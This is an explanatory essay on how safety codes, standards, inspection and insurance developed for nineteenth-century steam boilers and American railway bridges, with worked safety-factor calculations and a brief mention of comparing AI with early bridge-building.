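# How safety codes and standards emerged for boilers, bridges, electricity and chemicals, and whether AI can follow the same path

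## What safety codes, standards, licences and failure investigations are

Safety codes and standards are written technical rules for designing, building, running and inspecting things that can hurt people when they fail, such as boilers, bridges, electrical wiring and chemical plants. They are usually used alongside licences for the people who do the work, independent checks of their work, and published inquiries into failures. Most of these measures came after the technologies they cover. Shields writes in *Safety Engineering* that engineers in the early Industrial Revolution focused on making machines that were reliable and profitable, and paid little attention to safety. Codes for gas, electricity, buildings, boilers and explosives came towards the end of the nineteenth century.

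People built bridges for thousands of years before civil engineering was a profession, and the computer scientist Michael Jordan has compared today's AI with that early bridge-building. If the comparison holds, AI might develop safe practices as bridge-building did. That depends partly on which safety arrangements bridge-builders developed, because the term "safety standards" loosely covers half a dozen different ones, and a technology can have some of them for decades without the others.

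### What each arrangement adds to a bridge

A *standard* is a written technical rule that a group has agreed on. It binds only those who accept it or are made to follow it. One standard might describe how a laboratory should pull a steel bar apart to measure its strength, so that a railway company buying steel for a bridge can compare steel from two mills. A *specification* is the requirements that a buyer sets for one product or structure. For the railway's bridge, it would include the length of the span, the weight of the heaviest train and the grade of steel. It protects this railway's passengers, but not people who use a bridge that another company builds carelessly.

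A *code* is a collection of standards in a form that a government or an insurer can enforce. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private American body, defines a code partly by its suitability for adoption into law, according to the lexicon entry *Code* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which publishes more than 500 standards, notes that people often use "code" and "standard" interchangeably.

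A *consensus standard* is written by a committee of the groups it affects, under set rules for comment and voting. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines the process for federal agencies in its circular *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*. Interested parties must be able to take part, and no single interest may dominate. Members must have notice, time to object, a fair way of settling conflicts and a right of appeal. Decisions require general agreement but not unanimity. ASME sorts its committee members into users, manufacturers, insurers, testing laboratories, regulators and a general group of academics and consultants, so that no group can dominate. This is ASME's own account, and balanced membership is easier to arrange than balanced participation. OMB warns agencies that fees and modes of participation can keep out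 small firms, public interest groups and the general public.

*Licensing* is a legal rule that only people who have shown competence may do or approve certain work. For the bridge, a licensed engineer has to approve the drawings and can lose the licence for approving bad ones. No code can cover every riverbed, so somebody has to use judgment in the cases the written rules do not cover, and a licence gives that person a reason to refuse an employer who wants a cheaper pier. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which Shields quotes, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public".

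The railway still has to find out whether the builder did what the documents require. OMB calls any demonstration of this *conformity assessment*, which includes the supplier's own declaration, testing, inspection and certification. A *third-party audit* is a check of a company's safety claims by an organisation independent of it. An auditor of the bridge can measure the plates and test the steel against the code. Without a code, the auditor could only compare the bridge with whatever the builder had promised, which may be very little. Independence also has drawbacks, and the circular's preamble shows that OMB favoured neither suppliers' declarations nor third-party certification in general, leaving the choice to each agency.

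A *failure investigation* is an organised inquiry into why something failed, such as a bridge that collapsed, with published findings. If a company privately works out why its bridge collapsed, it can fix its own designs while its competitors go on building the same fault. Publishing the findings lets competitors learn from the collapse too. An investigation can also uncover a kind of failure that no committee had thought to write a rule about.

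### The factor of safety

The *factor of safety* is the load at which a part would fail, divided by the load its designer expects it to carry. A steel bar that breaks at 50,000 pounds per square inch and carries 10,000 has a factor of safety of 5.

Designers mostly do this calculation in reverse, choosing the safety factor first and then working out the size of the bar. If the bar has to hold up 200,000 pounds and the designer wants a factor of 5, the steel may carry 10,000 pounds per square inch, so the bar needs a cross-section of 20 square inches. A factor of 2 would allow 25,000 pounds per square inch and a cross-section of only 8 square inches. The larger factor therefore takes two and a half times as much steel. Hansson concludes more generally in *Safety Factors* that designers always have to balance the danger of too little reserve against the cost of reserve that nobody uses.

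Each factor refers to one way of failing. If the same bar begins to stretch permanently, or yield, at 30,000 pounds per square inch, its factor against yielding is 3, while its factor against breaking remains 5. *Seeing the whole picture* (2026), a safety column from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), gives factors for steel of 1.67 against yielding and 2.00 against rupture, so a factor of 5 is generous by present practice.

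*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists five things that engineers intend the margin to cover: heavier loads than they foresaw, worse material, imperfect theory of how the part fails, possibly unknown kinds of failure, and human error. The bar illustrates the first three. Suppose the trains are 50% heavier than expected, which raises the stress to 15,000. Suppose also that the designer's theory left out some bending, which raises the stress by another third to 20,000, and that the steel came from a poor batch that breaks at 40,000. The true factor is then 40,000 / 20,000 = 2, so the bar holds despite all three errors.

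Engineers increasingly calculate the probability of failure, but Hansson gives two reasons why they still use the cruder safety factor. First, failures come from extreme cases, such as an unusually weak bar under an unusually heavy train, where test data are thinnest. Two statistical curves can fit the same measurements equally well and still give very different estimates of how often a very weak bar occurs. Second, engineers cannot easily correct a calculation for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong. Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two methods complement each other.

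A margin against breaking protects against the fourth item on Hansson's list, unknown kinds of failure, only if the unforeseen danger raises the stress or weakens the steel, and only up to the size of the margin. If the same bar is long and thin, and is stood upright and loaded from above, it will buckle sideways at a stress that depends on its length and may be far below 50,000. A designer who had never heard of buckling would still correctly calculate a factor of 5 against breaking, but the bar would fail by buckling instead. Choosing a larger factor would not reliably fix this, because the designer does not know which quantities to calculate it from.

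Whether safety factors cover human error, the fifth item, is disputed. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* (2021), a structural engineering paper, attributes the large majority of structural failures to human error and argues that safety factors by their nature do not cover it. The disagreement seems to be partly about the size of the error. A factor of 5 covers a slip that overstates the bar's strength by a third, but not a misplaced decimal point or a bar that somebody forgot to install.

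For most of history, engineers chose safety factors from experience, according to *Factors of safety* (2025), an engineering blog post. Years without a collapse support the existing factor but also tempt people to reduce it, until a previously unknown kind of failure occurs. Factors can also be too low for well-known kinds of failure. Fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated loads, is a leading cause of failure in steel bridges. Maljaars (2022) concluded from measurements and probabilistic models that the Eurocodes, Europe's structural design standards, recommend fatigue factors that are too low.

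### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

A *prescriptive* rule specifies the design, such as the grade of steel or a maximum rivet spacing of six inches. A *goal-based* rule specifies the result and lets the builder choose the method. For example, it might require a bridge to carry a train of a stated weight without sagging more than an inch. ASME describes technical standards as traditionally prescriptive. OMB tells federal agencies to prefer goal-based rules, which it calls performance standards, where feasible.

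The distinction between requiring a result and requiring a particular device is unclear in practice. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes a court's 1988 remark that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark differs little from requiring headlights. Mercatus replies that technology might one day offer a cheaper way to see, which a carmaker could use only under the rule requiring that the driver be able to see.

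The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, from an American study of safety rules in hazardous industries, adds a second question, which is whether the rule addresses one link in the chain leading to an accident or the accident as a whole. Combining the two questions gives four types of rule. The bridge examples here are illustrations.

| Type of rule | Example for a bridge | Main advantage | Main drawback |
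|---|---|---|---|
| One required action | Use steel of a stated grade | Inspectors can check it easily | Builders cannot switch to a better method |
| One required result | Carry a stated test load without sagging more than an inch | Builders choose the method | Measuring the result can be costly or unreliable |
| A required way of managing the whole risk | Analyse how the bridge could fail, write a safety plan and revise it regularly | Works where results are hard to measure | Regulators need the expertise to judge each plan |
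| Responsibility for the final outcome | Pay for the harm if the bridge falls | Aims directly at the harm | Firms may discount the risk, or go bankrupt before they pay |

Rules that hold people responsible for outcomes are ancient. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), a law review article, traces such rules in building back to the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, which punished a builder if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner.

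The National Academies point out that the usual labels for regulations are confusing. Officials use "performance-based" both for rules that require a result and for rules that require a way of managing risk, and some call the second kind "goal-based". An important example is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A law that requires a safety case requires an activity, writing and defending the argument, which a company can do badly. The rule looks goal-based because it leaves the company a good deal of freedom over its design.

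The choice among these types depends on how much people already know. Someone has to understand steel well before a rule can require a particular grade, and requiring a result means little without a reliable test for it. Where neither the knowledge nor the test exists, a regulator can still order companies to study their own risks or make them pay for the damage. Both approaches leave it mostly to the companies to work out how to prevent harm.

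### How a private standard becomes binding

Private bodies write most of these rules but have no power to enforce them. According to ASME's *Standards & Certification FAQ*, the society cannot force any manufacturer, inspector or installer to follow its standards.

The simplest way to make a standard binding is to put it in a contract. A railway can require in its contract that welders work to a named section of ASME's boiler code, and a builder who signs must comply or face a claim for breach. Large buyers can spread a standard through an industry this way without any new law, but a contract binds only the parties to it.

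Insurers can press owners to meet privately agreed standards. An insurer can refuse to cover a structure that does not meet a standard, or charge more for it, and can send its own inspector. The owner is legally free to go without cover, though lenders and customers may not accept that. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be safe. The National Academies observe that firms may underrate their liability when insurance limits what they would have to pay, so the effect of insurance depends heavily on whether the insurer checks the risk before covering it.

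Standards can also carry weight in court through the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A published standard is some evidence of what reasonable care requires. Someone injured by a falling bridge can cite the standard that the builder ignored. A builder who followed the standard can cite it in defence, though this does not guarantee success. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs without working radios, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that an entire trade may lag in adopting new devices and that "courts must in the end say what is required". According to the extract reprinted in Whitney's *Economics 319*, only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with radios, but the lack of a general custom did not excuse the others. Such judgments come after the harm and can leave the next builder unsure what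 a court will require.

*Adoption into law* occurs when a legislature or agency makes a privately written standard binding. ASME reports that all 50 US states have incorporated its boiler code into their laws. A 1995 federal statute requires US agencies to use consensus standards instead of their own rules unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. An agency usually adopts a standard by reference, which means that its regulation names the standard without reprinting it.

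Incorporating standards into law by reference saves governments a great deal of work but creates some problems. A law may cite a particular edition of a standard and keep citing it after engineers have revised it. Maine's *State Adopted NFPA Standards* lists the 2018 edition of the NFPA's fire code and a 2005 edition of its standard for foam extinguishing systems. OMB asks federal agencies to review the standards they have incorporated every three to five years. Public access is also a problem because standards bodies hold copyright in their texts, and ASME, for one, funds its committees by selling its standards. When OMB revised its circular, some commenters argued that standards should be free to read online once they became part of a regulation. OMB did not require that, but it gave agencies factors to weigh, including cost, and told them to explain how the public could get a copy.

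Adopted codes usually include an *exemption of existing installations*, a provision that leaves anything built earlier outside the new rule. Under the Nebraska State Fire Marshal's *Nebraska Amendments to NFPA 1 2012 Edition*, for example, the current provisions of the standards that the code refers to do not apply to facilities that existed or had approval before the code took effect, unless the code specifies otherwise. An exemption makes a new code easier to pass, because owners who do not have to rebuild have less reason to oppose it. But the older installations stay as dangerous as they were, and the accident rate may take as long to fall as owners take to replace them.

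## Steam boilers: government formulas and insurers' inspections, 1823–1915

When Parliament considered safety rules for boilers in 1817, Britain already had thousands of them. In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, a comparison of British and French practice, Fressoz writes that applying a standard to old boilers would have been impractical, and exempting them would have given their owners an unfair advantage over buyers of new ones. France had only about two hundred steam engines in the early 1820s, and it imposed detailed rules in 1823, before any boiler had exploded there. Britain left safety to owners and then to insurers. The United States regulated steamboat boilers but had almost no rules for those on land until the twentieth century.

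A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom burst. Early in the nineteenth century, engineers such as Richard Trevithick began using pressures above 30, which saved coal but put much more strain on the iron. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes poorly built boilers run by people who did not understand them. Workers put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy who had complete charge of the boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

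### The French formula

The French rules were a compromise. In 1823, after hearing of explosions in England and the United States, the interior minister decided to ban high-pressure engines near homes, effectively banning them from cities. Industrialists objected, and the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a technical solution. The Academy's commission included the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and the physicist André-Marie Ampère. Its rules made boilers safer but also made it legal to run them among houses. Similar rules did the same for a giant gas tank in Paris.

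Louis XVIII signed the *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression* on 29 October 1823. It covered engines working above two atmospheres. An owner had to declare the working pressure, and the boiler had to withstand five times that pressure in a hydraulic test before anyone could sell or use it. Each boiler needed two safety valves, each able to release the steam alone. The worker tending the fire could reach one, but the other sat under a locked grille and the owner kept the key. A wall a metre thick had to separate the boiler from neighbouring houses and workshops, and nobody could live or work above the boiler.

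The ordinance also required two discs of soft alloy in the top of the boiler. The temperature of steam over boiling water rises with its pressure, so a disc that melts at a known temperature can limit the pressure. One disc had to give way when the steam was 10°C hotter than it would be at the boiler's stamped pressure, and a larger one when it was 20°C hotter. In a boiler stamped for five atmospheres, where the steam is at about 152°C, the discs would have opened at roughly six and a half and eight atmospheres.

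In a circular of 16 April 1828, Fressoz (2014), in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820*, found what he believes is the first equation to fix the legal form of a technical object:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum wall thickness, d is the boiler's diameter and n is its maximum working pressure in atmospheres. The formula subtracts 1 from n because the outside air presses back with one atmosphere. The formula makes sense if the thickness is in millimetres and the diameter in centimetres. A boiler one metre across, working at five atmospheres, then needs a wall of 0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3 = 10.2 millimetres. If the diameter were also in millimetres, the same boiler would need a wall 75 millimetres thick.

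The strength of the iron supports this reading. Of the 10.2 millimetres, 7.2 depend on the pressure, and the other 3 presumably allowed for rust and wear. The stress in the wall of a cylinder is the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the thickness. At four atmospheres, or about 59 pounds per square inch, the stress in a 7.2-millimetre wall is 59 × 1,000 / (2 × 7.2), or about 4,100 pounds per square inch. Wrought-iron plate broke at roughly 45,000 to 50,000. The factor of safety was therefore 11 or 12 in solid plate and less at the riveted seams, close to the factor of 10 that Fressoz reports for French boilers.

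The French state needed a large margin because it did little to check boilers once they were in use. A mining engineer in each *département* visited once a year, looked only at the outside of the boilers, and mostly confirmed that the required devices were present. The Société Industrielle de Mulhouse, an association of manufacturers, refused to apply the 1828 rules strictly. It thought them dangerous because nobody could check whether the second valve, which was kept under lock, had stuck to its seat. According to an engineering school's 1830 manual, compliance protected owners in court even though most accidents came from poor maintenance. The mining engineers also had a reason to overlook bad maintenance, since a worn-out boiler reflected badly on the official who had inspected it. Their accident reports often blamed the workers.

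### Fairbairn's association and the insurers

British owners opposed government rules because they considered their factories private property and expected any technical standard to be obsolete as soon as it passed. They also argued that no sensible owner would risk the cost of an explosion. But Bartrip's figures show that explosions rose from 104 in the 1840s, which killed 209 people, to 483 in the 1860s, which killed 710. Better recording and the spread of steam power account for some of the increase.

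For most of the nineteenth century, the only official inquiry into a factory explosion was a coroner's inquest, which was held only if somebody had died. The jurors rarely understood boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that people often took this verdict "as a licence for a repetition of neglect".

In 1854 Fairbairn and a group of Manchester industrialists founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The association's engineers visited regularly, reported on the boilers' condition and advised on saving coal. The association recommended a factor of safety of 5, half the French figure. Fairbairn thought safety depended more on the quality of the metal than on its thickness.

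Fairbairn refused to offer insurance. He feared that an owner who expected compensation for an explosion would take less trouble to prevent one, which economists now call moral hazard. The association's committee said that such carelessness should be punished rather than rewarded. Customers disagreed, because if an inspected boiler burst, the owner bore the whole cost and the association lost nothing. In 1859 the association's chief engineer left to found an insurance company. In 1864 the association gave in and accepted financial liability for boilers it had inspected. By 1865 the insurance company covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association had fewer than 2,000.

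Insurers countered moral hazard by spending most of the premium on prevention. The Steam Boiler Insurance Company charged 20 shillings a year for each boiler, 17 for inspection and 3 for insurance. On 10,000 boilers, the 3 shillings would bring in £1,500 a year, enough to pay £750 per claim if two boilers exploded but only £250 if six did. Finding a corroded plate before it burst therefore saved the insurer money. The company's engineers visited five times a year and examined the inside of the boiler on one of those visits, so they could follow the corrosion from year to year and propose repairs. Premiums also rose with a boiler's age, which made old boilers more expensive to keep.

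Inspection by insurers had gaps. Many owners insured their boilers for only a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get cheap inspections, and with so little at stake the insurer sometimes did not inspect. Owners disliked stopping production for an internal examination. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could refuse to renew the policy but could not shut the boiler down. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told Parliament in 1870 that some owners had kept using boilers his company had rejected, sometimes with disastrous results.

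The inspection bodies and insurers campaigned against compulsory inspection. Members of Parliament introduced a bill for government inspection in 1869 but withdrew it after insurers lobbied them. A select committee, whose chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association, then studied the question. It rejected compulsory inspection, arguing that preventable explosions were too rare to justify the measure and that inspection would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 gave the Board of Trade power to investigate explosions, including those that killed nobody, but did not require inspections beforehand. The first British regulations for industrial boilers came in 1902, 85 years after Parliament first considered the subject.

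### France drops the formula

By the 1860s French industrialists were blaming the thickness rule for their country's slower industrialisation. The formula ignored the quality of the metal, so a maker who used better plate still had to make it just as thick. In January 1865 the government abolished both the thickness requirement and the mining engineers' annual visits. Manufacturers in Mulhouse founded an owners' association that year on the Manchester model, and eleven more followed in France between 1870 and 1900. An 1880 decree required yearly internal and external inspections but did not specify who should do them.

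The evidence that the formula held back French industry is weak. Before a trade agreement with Britain in 1860, the French government asked boilermakers why British boilers cost 30 to 40% less. The boilermakers had good reason to complain about a costly regulation, but they blamed the price of coal, iron and copper and the larger, better-equipped British workshops. Expensive coal also encouraged French factories to adopt efficient high-pressure engines sooner than British ones did.

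The rule may even have encouraged an important invention, the boiler that heats water inside narrow tubes. Because the required thickness rose with the diameter, large boilers at high pressure needed very heavy plate. At ten atmospheres, a boiler one metre across needed a wall of 19.2 millimetres, but a tube ten centimetres across needed only 4.6. After 1850 the French engineer Julien Belleville developed a boiler with such tubes and advertised it as explosion-proof. The Royal Navy chose Belleville boilers for its cruisers in the 1890s. Fressoz concludes that the safety rules probably did not hinder innovation. They seem to have encouraged designers to use small tubes but given them little reason to use stronger metal in large boilers.

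### Did inspection prevent explosions?

In the 1860s boilers exploded at about the same rate in both countries, roughly 6 a year per 10,000. Fressoz puts the rate for boilers inspected by British insurers at about 2. This difference may overstate what inspection achieved, because a witness told the 1870 select committee that the firms paying for inspection were those that kept their boilers in good order anyway.

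National figures give a partial test of whether inspection itself made boilers safer. If insurance merely attracted careful owners, its spread would have moved safe boilers into the insured group without reducing the total number of explosions. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated that fewer than 20,000 boilers, under a fifth of the total, had independent inspection in 1870. If a fifth of boilers exploded at a rate of 2 and all boilers together at a rate of 6, the rate for the rest was 7. By the 1880s insurers covered about half of British boilers. If insured boilers had still exploded at a rate of 2 and the rest at 7, the national rate would have fallen to 4.5. Fressoz's figure for 1882–92 is 4.9, which fits the view that inspection made newly insured boilers safer.

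| Country, 1882–92 | Explosions a year per 10,000 boilers | People killed a year per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

These must be yearly rates, although Fressoz's table does not label them that way. Bartrip lists 37 to 42 British explosions a year from 1882 to 1885. With 100,000 to 120,000 boilers in the country, that is 3 to 4 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers. A total for the whole period would be about ten times as high.

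The French figures complicate the case for insurance. France's rate also fell, from about 6 to 4.8, although the state had dropped its thickness rule and owners' associations inspected only a minority of boilers. Boilers in both countries were probably becoming safer for other reasons. Bartrip suggests several for Britain. Makers began to replace wrought iron with stronger mild steel from 1865, and machine riveting became normal in the 1870s. An 1880 law also made it easier for injured workers to claim against employers. Bartrip concludes that private inspection never controlled explosions, because owners could refuse it, but Fressoz gives it much of the credit for the British decline.

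Nobody took a census of British boilers, so the size of the decline in the explosion rate is also uncertain. Bartrip's counts for the early 1880s imply a lower rate than Fressoz's table, and therefore a larger improvement than France's. But Bottomley argues in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* that Britain used steam more widely than historians had thought. If it had more boilers in the 1860s than insurers estimated, the rate then was below 6 and the later fall was smaller. Whichever estimates are right, explosions fell from about 48 a year in the 1860s to 39 in 1882–85, and deaths from 71 to 31, while the number of boilers grew. Inspection probably prevented some explosions, but the gap between 6 and 2 overstates its effect.

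### The American steamboat acts

American boilers on land had no comparable oversight, but Congress had acted much earlier on steamboats. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives an estimate of some 3,270 deaths from steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848. In 1830 the destruction of the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded, and showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. Only 500 separate copies of their report appeared, and few people on the rivers knew of it until the Patent Office reprinted long extracts in 1849.

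Congress passed the first federal safety regulation in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The act required inspections every six months but did not specify what inspectors should look for. Inspectors' only pay for this work was $5 a visit from a boat's owner, and inspections were often careless or fraudulent. The act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

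The 1852 act corrected several of these faults. It created a federal inspection service and had the government pay the inspectors, who tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It capped the working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, required a locked safety valve and an adequate supply of water, and let inspectors license engineers and pilots. Many western boat owners wanted the change because they would no longer have to pay for inspections. Some engineers were less willing, and *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) recounts their revolt against one safety device that the Treasury introduced.

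Langlois and colleagues tested whether the two acts worked by comparing the number of explosions on western rivers with estimates of how far people travelled there. There was about one explosion per 13 million person-miles in 1825, one per 127 million in 1852 and one per 463 million in 1860, so most of the improvement came before the 1852 act. Much of it probably came from better equipment, such as a pump that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was docked. Older pumps ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water level fell and the fire overheated the exposed metal.

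After allowing for this trend, they found no effect from the 1838 act but a sharp drop in explosions after 1852. Explosions per mile were 77% lower in 1853 than the earlier trend predicted, though the gap had narrowed to 42% by 1860. They also tested other dates and found no significant break in 1848 or 1850, which makes it less likely that the new pumps and gauges of those years explain the drop. They still suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their results do not measure the effect of the research.

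They attribute the act's success mainly to the water-pressure tests, and call even thorough visual inspection essentially useless without them. That seems too strong given the experience of British insurers, whose engineers relied heavily on looking for corrosion. The inspectors of 1838 also had no criteria to apply and depended on the owner for their fee, so their poor results may have had little to do with the method.

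### Hartford, Brockton and the ASME Boiler Code

In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed at least 1,500 people. It was carrying more than six times its permitted number of passengers (Budimir 2025, *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history*). The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began the following year and combined inspection with insurance, as British companies did. Budimir calls Hartford a driving force in boiler safety. Its inspectors may well have helped the firms that hired them, but the American explosion rate in 1882–92 was still four times the British rate. Fressoz writes that Hartford failed to attract customers and reduce risk as British insurers had. Many American boilers were cheap machines in sawmills scattered through forests, with little safety oversight.

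In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. After a public outcry, Massachusetts enacted boiler rules in 1908. ASME had published a code for testing boilers in 1884, but its first Boiler Code, with rules for building them, is dated 1914. Some accounts give 1915, the year ASME issued it.

Some companies opposed any regulation of boilers as government interference in private business, and some objected to limits on steam pressure. But once individual states began to legislate, manufacturers had good reason to want matching rules. If one state required a factor of safety of 5 and its neighbour required 6, a boiler for the second state would need plates a fifth thicker, and a manufacturer could not legally sell boilers there that it had already built for the first. Under a single code, a manufacturer could sell one design in every state that adopted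 the code. Common rules also protected careful manufacturers from competitors who cut prices by using thin plate. A company that would have preferred no regulation could therefore still have supported ASME's code over a different law in each state.

It is harder to establish how many explosions the code prevented. Fressoz's international comparison ends in 1892, more than twenty years before the code appeared. Most histories of such codes are also of limited help. In *Risk and the American Engineering Profession*, a study of the ASME code, Ferguson (1987) knew of only one historical inquiry into codes and standards that was critical rather than promotional or ceremonial.

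## American railway bridges: written specifications and state inspection, 1840–1900

On 29 December 1876, an iron railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, collapsed under a passenger train. The cars fell about 65 feet, and their heating stoves set them on fire. Aldrich's *Engineering Success and Disaster* puts the death toll at 89, though a committee of the Ohio legislature could only place it between 80 and 100. Engineers who examined the design found that one of the main parts had a factor of safety of 1.6, when good practice at the time required at least 5.

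American engineers had been able to calculate the forces in a bridge since the 1840s, so they could have found this weakness before the bridge opened, but nobody was required to consult them. Until the 1880s, states regulated railway bridges almost as little as factory boilers, and the first effective rules were those that railways wrote for their own suppliers.

### The Ashtabula bridge

The bridge was a truss, a frame of straight bars joined into triangles. A train's weight squeezes the bars along the top, called the top chord, and stretches those along the bottom, called the bottom chord. In William Howe's popular design, slanting wooden braces and upright iron rods connect the two chords. Amasa Stone, the railway's president, had built many wooden Howe trusses, and at Ashtabula he used the same design for a 157-foot span made entirely of iron. According to Griggs's *Ashtabula Bridge Failure*,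 Stone dismissed an engineer who told him the braces were too weak. Another engineer, who had supervised construction, later testified that he thought the bridge was "rather an experiment".

A wooden chord is thick enough to resist bending sideways, but iron is so much stronger that a designer can use far thinner pieces. Stone made the top chord from five slender iron beams laid side by side without fastening them together, so each could buckle on its own. Three engineers appointed by the legislature calculated that riveting small diagonal plates across the beams would have made the bridge safe. The beams could then have bent only in their stiff direction, in which they were about five times as strong, and over a shorter length, which doubled their strength again. That would have raised a chord's factor of safety from 1.6 to about 16, and Stone could have used much less iron.

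Even a safety factor of 1.6 was too high, because the calculation treated the train as standing still. George Vose, an engineering professor who campaigned for safer bridges, believed that a fast train strained a bridge as much as a stationary train twice as heavy. If the train made up half the load on the chord, doubling its effect would raise the total load by half and cut the safety factor to about 1.07. Vose's *Bridge Disasters in America* adds that other parts of the bridge had a factor of only 1.2 to begin with.

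Most engineers who studied the Ashtabula collapse saw it as the predictable result of ignorance. Theodore Cooper, a leading bridge engineer, said it had taught them nothing new. But the top chord had been too weak from the day the bridge opened, so that weakness does not explain why the bridge stood for eleven years and then fell under an ordinary train. *Collapse of Ashtabula Bridge on December 29, 1876* (Gasparini and Fields, 1993) concludes that a flawed iron casting very likely cracked through fatigue and then broke suddenly. Only one of the original investigators had noticed the flaw, and most of the others considered only whether the parts could carry a steady load. If Gasparini and Fields are right, the investigation found a serious fault but probably not the one that brought the bridge down, and stiffening the top chord would have left the bad casting in place.

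August Wöhler had published experiments in Germany on metal fatigue, but American engineers absorbed the results only gradually in the 1880s. As late as 1887, Vose wrote that good iron with a proper margin did not deteriorate under repeated loading and that no engineer thought about the question any more.

### Cheap bridges and heavier trains

American railways had to cover long distances with little capital and little traffic revenue, so they built mostly in wood, which was cheap and quick to put up. George Morison, a prominent bridge engineer, defended this as good engineering because, for many years, repeatedly replacing the timber cost less than paying interest on the extra price of iron.

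The railways also built bridges with little strength to spare, and then trains grew heavier. Locomotives on the Baltimore & Ohio weighed about 10.5 tons in 1835, 52.6 tons in 1873 and 80.4 tons by the 1890s. One railway's bridge engineer, Albert Robinson, calculated that building short spans for heavier trains from the start would have cost less than strengthening them later. His answer depended on the interest rate. Suppose strengthening a bridge after ten years costs $2,000, and spending an extra $1,000 at the start would avoid that expense. Invested for ten years, the $1,000 would grow to about $1,630 at 5% interest, making the stronger bridge cheaper, but to about $2,160 at 8%, making the weaker bridge cheaper. Aldrich notes that at 8% most of Robinson's heavier bridges would not have paid for themselves, and concludes that many railways overloaded their bridges for sound financial reasons.

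Wooden bridges needed constant maintenance, and many did not get it. In January 1878 a wooden Howe truss at Tariffville, Connecticut, fell under an excursion train and killed 13 people. An engineer working for the state had declared it safe two months earlier. Mansfield Merriman of Yale found that the upper chord was rotten and had only 72% of the cross-section it needed.

Tariffville's iron rods were also poor, though this was not apparent from the usual factor of safety, which was based on breaking strength. According to Vose, the iron broke at 47,560 pounds per square inch but began to stretch permanently at 19,000, and a train could load it to 22,000. The factor of safety was therefore about 2.2 against breaking but only 0.86 against permanent stretching. Vose argued that designers should base the factor on the stress at which iron begins to stretch permanently, since a rod that has done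 so is already unfit for use.

Aldrich estimates that one iron bridge in 4,445 and one wooden bridge in 726 failed each year in 1888–89. The estimate combines two surveys. Cooper asked railways how many bridges they had, received figures covering about 37% of the country's track, and scaled them up to 24,450 iron and 15,250 wooden bridges longer than 20 feet. Charles Stowell, New York's bridge inspector, used reports mainly from the *Railroad Gazette* to count 11 failures of iron bridges and 42 of wooden bridges or bridges of unknown material over the two years. The yearly rate for iron is therefore 11 / (2 × 24,450), or one in 4,445.

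These rates are rough. Three more iron failures would have changed the iron rate to about one in 3,500. Stowell left out trestles, which carry the track on rows of timber legs, and Aldrich calculates that including them would raise the rate for wooden structures to one in 534. Stowell also left out bridges that burned or washed away when no train was involved. Nobody can calculate how much worse the American record was than the British one, because the Board of Trade told Cooper it had no figures. Most people at the time thought the difference was large.

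The most common single cause of bridge failures was derailed trains knocking them down. Relatively few bridges collapsed simply because a train was too heavy, so weak design was a less common cause than the Ashtabula collapse might suggest.

### The railways' printed specifications

Before the Civil War, travelling builders with no formal training put up many railway bridges. In the 1860s, specialised companies took over both design and construction. Neither arrangement let the railway check whether the builder was honest or competent. In 1873 Morison, then at the Erie Railroad, wrote the first detailed printed specification for bridges, and other large railways soon issued their own.

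The Cincinnati Southern's specification, which Vose reprints in part, required the builder to design for a standard train of two coupled locomotives of 66 tons each, followed by loaded cars of 20 tons each. The builder had to add 25% to the calculated force in any part that a moving train would load suddenly, and 50% in the hangers and riveted joints that supported the floor. No iron in tension could carry more than 10,000 pounds per square inch. The iron had to withstand 50,000 pounds per square inch without breaking and 25,000 without stretching permanently, so the factors of safety were 5 against breaking and 2.5 against permanent stretching.

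Suppose a standing train put 20,000 pounds on one hanger. Ignoring the weight of the bridge, the 50% addition raises the load to 30,000 pounds, so the hanger needs a cross-section of 3 square inches instead of 2. The rods at Tariffville would have failed the specification on all three counts, because the iron was too weak, stretched too easily and carried more than twice the permitted stress.

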